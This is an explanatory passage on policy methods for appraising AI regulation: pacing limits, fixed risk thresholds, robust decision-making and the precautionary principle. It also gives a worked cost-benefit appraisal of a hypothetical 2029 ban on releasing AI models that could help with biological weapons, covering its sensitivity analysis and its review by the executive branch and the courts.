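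The regulator sets the limit at the pace it would choose if it were expanding the technology itself, using only its own information. A developer with no better information will go as fast as the limit allows, as the regulator intended. A developer who goes more slowly probably knows of a danger, and society gains from the extra caution. In either case, the outcome is at least as good as under the regulator's own plan. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy has a better worst-case guarantee. They also prove that, if the number of technology levels is finite, every other policy with the same guarantee is one the regulator would have reason to abandon later.

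The proof assumes that the developer never has more reason to slow down than society does, that there is only one developer, and that the expansion cannot be reversed. A developer facing competition might slow down because it lacks customers or chips, while a rival takes its place. A limit on each company would then not limit total use. Since the guarantee concerns the worst case, another policy could do better on average.

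### Fixed risk thresholds

Some industries set a limit on risk in advance and refuse any activity that exceeds it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

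Twelve deaths a year among a million patients using the dosing system is a risk of 1.2 in 100,000, which lies between the British nuclear limits. In that range, regulators expect an operator to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Testing that prevents six deaths for $20 million would probably count as reasonably practicable. But a government might accept a higher risk for these patients because they benefit directly from the system, whereas the people protected by the nuclear limits may gain little from the plant.

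A fixed limit leads to the same decision whether a product is worth $1 million or $100 billion. Officials can consider benefits when they set the limit, but only for a whole class of systems at once, which Koessler and colleagues see as particularly difficult for general-purpose AI. One advantage they see is that a limit set in advance makes it harder for a company to decide that a worrying estimate is acceptable after seeing it. However, the limit also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate.

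Risk estimates for AI are so unreliable that Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds. Officials first decide how much added risk is acceptable. Analysts then work out which capabilities would push the risk above that level, and developers test for those capabilities.

The second step is difficult. Suppose the government lets a model add at most 0.01 percentage points to the yearly chance of a successful biological attack by novices. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues measured only relative risk, so analysts would also need to know how likely an attack is without AI to tell whether a model exceeds that limit.

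The period that a limit covers also matters, because a low monthly limit can still allow a high total risk. The AI Futures Project has proposed a cap on the risk of catastrophe that each company may create per month, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* examines a cap of about 1.6%. If three companies each stayed at that cap for 30 months, the total risk would be about 77%. The simulated risk is much lower because the monthly risk stays below the cap most of the time.

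Governments may want to promise a limit on risk and also a limit on delay, since a long delay could let a rival overtake them. In the study's scenario, development would take 18 months at full speed and may take at most 12 months longer, or 30 in total. The final model would be 57 times as dangerous as the risk limit allows unless safety research reduced the danger. That research would take at least 17 months, even if it used all the computing power. If safety research were less than 0.57 times as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy could keep both promises.

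One policy can do this at 0.69 times or more. The developer spends a year using all its computing power for safety research, then follows its original development path. By then its computing power has grown, so the original path takes an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. At the 0.69 level, the policy leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with the 75% the scenario assumes at full speed.

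These numbers come from the AI Futures Project's judgments. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, and the model represents the rival only by a fixed deadline. The study is therefore more useful for showing what each kind of rule leaves uncertain than for its estimates. With a cap on risk, the delay grows to 25 months if safety research is half as productive as assumed. Fixed shares of computing power keep the dates certain but let the risk vary. If safety research achieves nothing, slowing development with fixed shares raises the risk of catastrophe by about five percentage points, because dangerous models stay in use for longer.

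### Robust decision-making

Researchers at RAND developed robust decision-making for problems in which people can't agree on probabilities. The analyst tests each option in many possible futures, looks for an option that does acceptably in most of them, then studies the futures in which that option fails and tries to improve it. Water agencies in the western United States have used the method to plan for climate change.

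One way to compare options is by regret, the gap between an option's result and the best result available in the same future. Suppose a capability is worth either $100 billion or $1 trillion, and its expected harm is either $20 billion or $600 billion. A testing rule costs a tenth of the value and prevents 60% of the harm. A ban eliminates both the value and the harm. The table gives the net benefit in billions of dollars for these invented figures.

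| | No restriction | Testing rule | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low value, low harm | 80 | 82 | 0 |
| High value, low harm | 980 | 892 | 0 |
| Low value, high harm | −500 | −150 | 0 |
| High value, high harm | 400 | 660 | 0 |
| Largest regret | 500 | 150 | 980 |

The testing rule is best in only two of the four futures, but it is never more than $150 billion worse than the best option. A government could choose it without first deciding how likely each future is.

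The ranking by largest regret depends on which futures the analyst includes. Suppose someone adds one in which the value is low, the harm is high and the tests detect nothing. The testing rule then yields −$510 billion, compared with zero for a ban. Its largest regret is now slightly greater than that of having no restriction, so a future that may be very unlikely has changed the ranking. An analyst should therefore publish the list of futures and let both sides add to it. It also helps to look for a better option instead of just picking the one whose largest regret is smallest. Here that might be a testing rule with an automatic halt if independent checks show that the tests are missing known dangers.

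The method suits decisions that officials can adjust later. It is less helpful when every option fails badly in some plausible future, because someone then has to judge how likely those futures are.

### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle has a mild form and a strict one. In the mild form, which governments adopted in the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Few people object to the mild form, but it seldom settles a dispute, because the sides usually disagree about which measures are cost-effective. In the strict form, nobody may proceed with a risky activity until they have shown that it is safe.

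The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that the strict form forbids everything, including regulation, because every choice carries some risk. A government can't show that automatic dosing is safe, but it can't show that a ban is safe either, since patients might die from doctors' mistakes that the system would have caught. Sunstein argued that people miss this contradiction because they notice some risks and overlook others. In the Golden Rice dispute, for example, opponents concentrated on possible harm from the crop, while supporters pointed to children who were already going blind.

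Defenders answer by limiting when the precautionary principle applies. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed using it only when nobody has reliable probabilities, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and people care relatively little about what they might gain by taking the risk. Other defenders add that a precaution must not itself create a danger that the principle would forbid. Sunstein has accepted a version limited to catastrophic harm. These limits remove the contradiction in many cases, but people can still disagree about whether the conditions hold.

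A narrow ban on models that help design dangerous viruses could meet the conditions fairly well if most medical research could continue with other tools. A ban on all superintelligent AI is a harder case. Its supporters can point to extinction as the unacceptable outcome, but people have a great deal to gain by taking the risk if superintelligence could lengthen lives as much as Bostrom assumes. Counting future generations strengthens the case for applying the principle.

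### Matching rules to situations

Break-even analysis is a sensible first step in any appraisal, since it takes little work and shows which number matters most. Which rule to use after that depends mainly on whether the harm is reversible, how people could discover it, and whether one developer or many could cause it. The suggestions for cases with many developers are less well supported, because none of the models of adoption and pacing includes a rival that can respond to the government's policy.

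| | One developer | Many developers |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible harm that testing can reveal | Limited test, then approval or withdrawal | The same test for every developer whose system crosses a capability threshold |
| Reversible harm that only use can reveal | Early release, with monitoring and the power to withdraw the system | Early release, with shared incident reports and the power to withdraw any developer's system |
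| Irreversible harm that testing can reveal | Wait for the results if the risk is above the option-value threshold | Wait if the others are likely to wait too; otherwise use robust decision-making to compare options under different responses by rivals |
| Irreversible harm that only use can reveal | Adaptive speed limit if early harm would be small; precautionary ban if it could be catastrophic and little would be lost | A joint limit on total use if governments can enforce it; otherwise robust decision-making, with spending on defenses among the options |

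## Writing up the appraisal and planning its review

Suppose Congress tells the Commerce Department to ban, for all of 2029, the public release of any new AI model that scores above a set level on tests of how much it could help someone make a biological weapon. Developers may still build such models and use them internally, vetted testers keep access, and models already on sale can still be sold. The example uses 2029 because Commerce needs time to write the rule and because the growth scenarios of Korinek and colleagues include figures for the start of 2030. An earlier ban would probably cost less, because almost all the divergence between their scenarios comes after 2027.

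### A worked appraisal

Every input marked "assumed" is an invention for the sake of the example.

| Input | Low | Central | High | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency employees, for two years | 50 | 150 | 500 | Assumed |
| Final compliance cost ÷ estimate | 0.25 | 0.78 | 4.85 | Errors in past estimates |
| Net loss from delaying all AI by a year | $55 billion | $55 billion | $480 billion | Korinek and colleagues, modest and substantial scenarios |
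| Share of that loss the ban would cause | 5% | 20% | 50% | Assumed |
| Yearly chance of an attack without the new models | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | Assumed |
| Increase in that chance from the new models | 0% | 40% | 162% | Hong and colleagues' trial; applying it to 2029 models is assumed |
| Share of the increase the ban prevents | 20% | 50% | 80% | Assumed |
| American deaths in an attack | 100,000 | 1 million | 10 million | Assumed |

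The budget score would include $72 million for 150 employees over two years, at the Congressional Budget Office's figure of $240,000 per employee per year. They would spend one year writing the rule and one year enforcing it. The score would leave out lost tax revenue, which would be about $4.8 billion in the central case, where GDP falls by $27 billion.

*Compliance cost.* The ban's compliance cost can be estimated the way the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) estimated the cost of its 2024 rule on merger filings. According to *Chamber of Commerce v. Federal Trade Commission* (2026), a decision of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Texas, the FTC multiplied 68 extra hours per filing by $583 an hour for executives and lawyers, then by 3,515 filings, to get $139.3 million a year. If developers test 40 models, spend 2,000 hours on each and pay outside testers $2 million per model,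 the ban would cost them $127 million at the same hourly rate. Adjusting for errors in past estimates lowers this to $99 million.

*Forgone benefit.* Development continues under the ban, so customers' losses are temporary. They grow during 2029 as unreleased models accumulate, then shrink once the ban ends. If they shrink as fast as they grew, they add up to one year of losses at the peak rate. In the modest scenario, that is $55 billion for a delay to all AI, after subtracting the cost of extra capital. But people would keep finding new uses for the models already on sale, so in the central case the ban causes only a fifth of that loss, $11 billion.

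The modest scenario is a reasonable central case. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey that ended in February 2026, found the same median forecast among economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, expert forecasters and the public: annual growth of 2.5% by 2030, compared with a usual forecast of 2.0%. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the economists gave exceptionally rapid AI progress a 14% chance. An analyst can't simply use this figure as the probability of the extreme growth scenario, because it is a forecast about AI's abilities.

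*Harm avoided.* The new models add 0.4 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of an attack, and the ban prevents half of that, or 0.02 percentage points. A million deaths at $10 million each come to $10 trillion, so the harm avoided is worth $2 billion.

| Result | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget score | $24 million | $72 million | $240 million |
| Compliance cost | $32 million | $99 million | $610 million |
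| Forgone benefit | $2.8 billion | $11 billion | $240 billion |
| Harm avoided | $0 | $2 billion | $1.3 trillion |
| Break-even risk reduction, if an attack kills a million people | 0.03 points | 0.11 points | 2.4 points |

In the central case, the ban costs $11.2 billion and prevents $2 billion in harm, a net loss of $9.2 billion. The ban would have to reduce the risk more than five times as much to be worth its cost. The $1.3 trillion figure requires all four harm inputs to take their highest values at once, which is very unlikely.

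### Which inputs reverse the conclusion

The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their central values.

| Input changed | Net benefit at its low value | Net benefit at its high value |
|---|---|---|
| Agency employees | −$9.1 billion | −$9.3 billion |
| Compliance cost | −$9.1 billion | −$9.7 billion |
| Loss from delaying all AI | −$9.2 billion | −$94 billion |
| Share of that loss the ban would cause | −$0.9 billion | −$26 billion |
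| Yearly chance of an attack | −$11.2 billion | +$8.8 billion |
| Increase from the new models | −$11.2 billion | −$3.1 billion |
| Share of the increase prevented | −$10.4 billion | −$8.0 billion |
| Deaths in an attack | −$11.0 billion | +$8.8 billion |

Only a change in the chance of an attack or the number of deaths reverses the result. The ban becomes worthwhile if the yearly chance is above about 1 in 180, or if an attack would kill more than 5.6 million people. The two inputs that officials can estimate best, staff and compliance, make almost no difference.

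Changing one input at a time can miss combinations that change the result. If the ban causes 5% of the loss from delaying AI and also prevents 80% of the added risk, it has a net benefit of $0.3 billion, although neither change alone would produce a net benefit. The analyst should also vary the most important inputs in pairs.

The result also depends on what the government does during the year. If it builds defenses that it would not have built without the ban, and they halve the added risk for the following ten years, the ban's benefits rise by $17 billion at a 3% discount rate. This turns the net loss into a gain of about $8 billion, before subtracting the cost of the defenses.

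### Presenting the result

A summary should give the ranges before any total. For this ban, it might begin: "The ban would probably cost $3 billion to $240 billion, mostly in lost use of new models. The harm it prevents could be worth anywhere from nothing to more than $1 trillion. On our central assumptions, the costs exceed the benefits unless the yearly chance of an attack is above 1 in 180." A minister who reads only this opening will know to ask how likely an attack is.

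Effects without a figure should go in the same table as the others, with their likely direction and what would make them large. For this ban, they include what the testers learn, losses to customers abroad, and the effect on the risk of losing control of AI, which could outweigh everything else. If the ban lowered the chance of human extinction by one in 370,000, it would be worth its cost. If it raised the chance by that much, the net loss would double. The dispute over early release did not settle whether the ban would raise or lower the risk of losing control.

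The appraisal should give a source for each figure and say what that source stands to gain or lose. Anthropic, whose institute published the growth scenarios, would lose sales under the ban, so the outside survey is a useful check. Interests can affect even an estimate of hours. The official estimate for an earlier draft of the merger rule was 107 extra hours per filing, while the US Chamber of Commerce, which later sued, estimated about 242. The agency that wants a rule also has an interest, as do groups that campaign on AI risk and supply forecasts of it.

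The appraisal should compare the ban with at least two alternatives. The US government already has two voluntary arrangements, and the baseline should include them if both still exist in 2029. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* describes an order asking companies to share previews of powerful new models with the government before release. The White House finalized the testing framework in August 2026 but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026) reports that on September 29 the White House announced a safety pact that leaves enforcement to the companies.

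Each arrangement also suggests an alternative. Congress could attach penalties to the pact's promises, or make the previews compulsory and hold each model back for two months of government testing. A two-month hold would cost $1.8 billion in forgone benefits, about a sixth as much as the ban. If it prevented an assumed 30% of the added risk and cost as much to run as the ban, its net loss would be $0.8 billion, compared with $9.2 billion for the ban.

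At a 1-in-100 yearly chance of an attack, both the hold and the ban are worthwhile, but the hold does better. The ban prevents more harm, but the extra protection costs more than it is worth unless the yearly chance is above about 1 in 87. An appraisal that compared the ban only with doing nothing would not show that the hold is better.

A compulsory version would also need a rule for open models. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported that the voluntary plan exempts them. If a ban had the same exemption and an open model crossed the threshold, attackers could download it.

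### Review inside the government

Commerce would send the rule and its analysis to OIRA, the White House's regulatory review office. The Office of Management and Budget warned in its 2003 guidance that it might return a rule whose analysis fell short. The guidance also calls for formal probability analysis of rules with an impact above $1 billion. This ban would easily exceed that threshold, so Commerce would have to put probabilities on its inputs, not just ranges. If it gave equal weight to its three estimates of the chance of an attack, the expected harm avoided would rise from $2 billion to $7.3 billion, because the highest estimate dominates the average.

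Nobody has data for those weights. Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) calls the 2003 guidance vague about catastrophes whose probabilities can't be quantified, and adds that decision scientists haven't agreed on a solution either. Commerce would have to choose a method and defend it.

Some people who favor regulating frontier AI worry that requiring a cost-benefit analysis could block regulation. An analyst can at least roughly estimate the cost of slower innovation, but the harm that regulation is meant to prevent may never have happened before. The worked example has the same imbalance, since its cost estimates come partly from published scenarios and its benefit estimates rest almost entirely on assumptions.

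OIRA has rarely stopped a rule outright. Susan Dudley, who once headed the office, reported in 2022 that agencies withdrew about 6% of rules during review and that OIRA returned fewer than 1%. Weak analyses often got through. In *The Quality and Use of Regulatory Analysis in 2008*, Ellig and McLaughlin (2010) scored the analyses for economically significant rules proposed in 2008, and the average was 27 out of 60. About 20% of the rules showed signs that the analysis had influenced a significant decision, and more than 40% showed no sign that the agency had used it. An administration could probably get an AI rule it wanted past its own reviewers, and it could use the uncertain benefits as a reason to refuse one it didn't want.

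### Review in court

Courts used to be lenient too. Cass Sunstein, another former head of OIRA, thought that a $600 million rule to prevent a financial crisis could survive a legal challenge without any figure for its benefits. He took that view before the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, which ended Chevron deference, the practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means.

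The legal change can affect cost-benefit analysis because many statutes let an agency regulate as "appropriate" or "reasonable". In 2015 the Supreme Court held in *Michigan v. EPA* that "appropriate and necessary" required some attention to cost, and *Loper Bright* cites that case. Graham and Noe (2026), in *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review?*, argue that the best reading of such words will now usually require an agency to show that a rule does more good than harm. Both worked at OIRA under President George W. Bush and favor cost-benefit analysis. They also expect courts to examine agencies' reasoning more closely, citing another 2024 decision, *Ohio v. EPA*.

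The merger case shows how demanding a judge can be. In February 2026 the court struck down the FTC's rule requiring a longer merger form. The statute required the FTC to collect the information "necessary and appropriate" for spotting illegal mergers. The court read this to mean that the benefits must reasonably outweigh the costs, though it did not require a strict cost-benefit analysis. It accepted the FTC's cost estimate of $139.3 million a year and found the benefits "illusory or, at least, unsubstantiated". When asked, the FTC's lawyer could not name one illegal merger in 46 years that the new form would have caught. The court also objected that every company had to file the longer form, although the FTC investigates only about 8% of mergers, and that the agency had not properly explained why it rejected cheaper options.

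A rule on an undeployed AI capability would be hard to defend if every court applied that test, because no one can name a past disaster that the rule would have prevented. But the FTC had claimed that its old form was missing harmful mergers, and 46 years of using the form should have produced some evidence of that. Commerce would have no such record, and could point instead to laboratory trials, capability tests and incidents during safety exercises. The ruling also comes from a single district court, and the FTC appealed. The Fifth Circuit refused to suspend the ruling during the appeal, according to *FTC Reverts to Old HSR Form After Fifth Circuit Denial* (Bromley, English and Todaro, 2026). The same appeals court upheld the ban on future asbestos products without requiring figures for products not yet invented.

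Commerce should still expect a court to count forgone benefits. *Michigan v. EPA* defined cost as any disadvantage, not just the expense of complying, so an appraisal that reported only the $99 million in compliance costs would be easy to attack. Commerce would also have to explain why it chose the ban over the two-month hold, even though the hold does better in Commerce's own figures. Congress could reduce the legal risk by writing the ban into the statute or specifying what evidence of severe harm is enough. Without such wording, the argument that cost-benefit analysis could block an AI rule is considerably stronger than it was before 2024.

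### Building in correction

The appraisal's weakest inputs are ones that a year of work could improve, so the rule should say in advance what would change it.

| Evidence during the ban | Response |
|---|---|
| A trial finds that the new models make novices less than about three times as likely to succeed as models already on sale | Lift the ban |
| Anyone can download an equally capable model | Lift the ban for models at that level |
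| Testers fail to get past a model's safeguards | Release that model |
| Someone steals a banned model, or a tester misuses one | Tighten testers' access and security |

The threefold figure comes from the appraisal. With the other inputs at their central values, the ban breaks even when the new models make an attack 3.2 times as likely. Researchers could repeat the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues within the year, but they would need far more participants to get a clear answer.

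Lifting the ban may be quicker than tightening it. In October 2025, OIRA told agencies how it would streamline its review of deregulatory actions, according to Sidley's *OMB’s Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs Issues New Guidance* (2025). A stricter rule would not get this streamlined review, so Congress might have the tighter controls take effect automatically when the evidence appears.

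Data collection has to start before the ban does, or there will be nothing to compare the results with. Commerce could require developers to record which customers wanted a banned model, what they used instead and how much they paid. It could also count how many customers turned to foreign models. If more companies apply for tester access than Commerce can vet, it could choose among them by lottery and compare the winners with the losers. That would provide a measured value for the new models, which the original appraisal lacked.

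The law should also name and fund an evaluator that neither enforces the ban nor sells AI, such as the Government Accountability Office, which audits programs for Congress. A report due in September 2029 would give Congress three months before the ban expired. Fraas and colleagues recommend that agencies choose the outcomes, methods and data for a later study when they adopt a rule, because thorough studies are otherwise difficult. Without such plans, economists study whatever already has data. For example, most evaluations of cost cover power plants, because the government already collects detailed records on their boilers.

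### Whether anyone carries out the reviews

US agencies have a poor record of reviewing their rules. Every president since Jimmy Carter has urged them to do so, but Fraas and colleagues found that these reviews seldom compare a rule's actual costs and benefits and have mostly not become routine. A 2019 bill would have required agencies to plan a later analysis when they issued a major rule and then carry it out, but it did not become law. Of the 12 qualities that Ellig and McLaughlin scored, average scores were lowest for setting goals that someone could later check and for saying what data the agency would use.

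An expiry date is harder to ignore, because the restriction ends unless Congress acts. But Congress often renews it. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 barred new taxes on internet access for three years, and Congress extended the ban repeatedly before making it permanent in 2016. In 2006, Congress made permanent 14 of the 16 surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act that were due to expire. These cases are famous, not randomly chosen, so they don't show how often temporary laws become permanent.

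When Congress banned assault weapons in 1994, it set the ban to expire after ten years and ordered the Justice Department to study its effects. In 2004, researchers funded by the department reported that it was too early to assess those effects definitively, partly because millions of older guns and magazines had remained legal. The ban expired that September. An evaluation of a one-year AI ban that leaves existing models on sale could easily be just as inconclusive, so the law should specify whether the ban ends or continues if the evaluator can't tell whether it worked.
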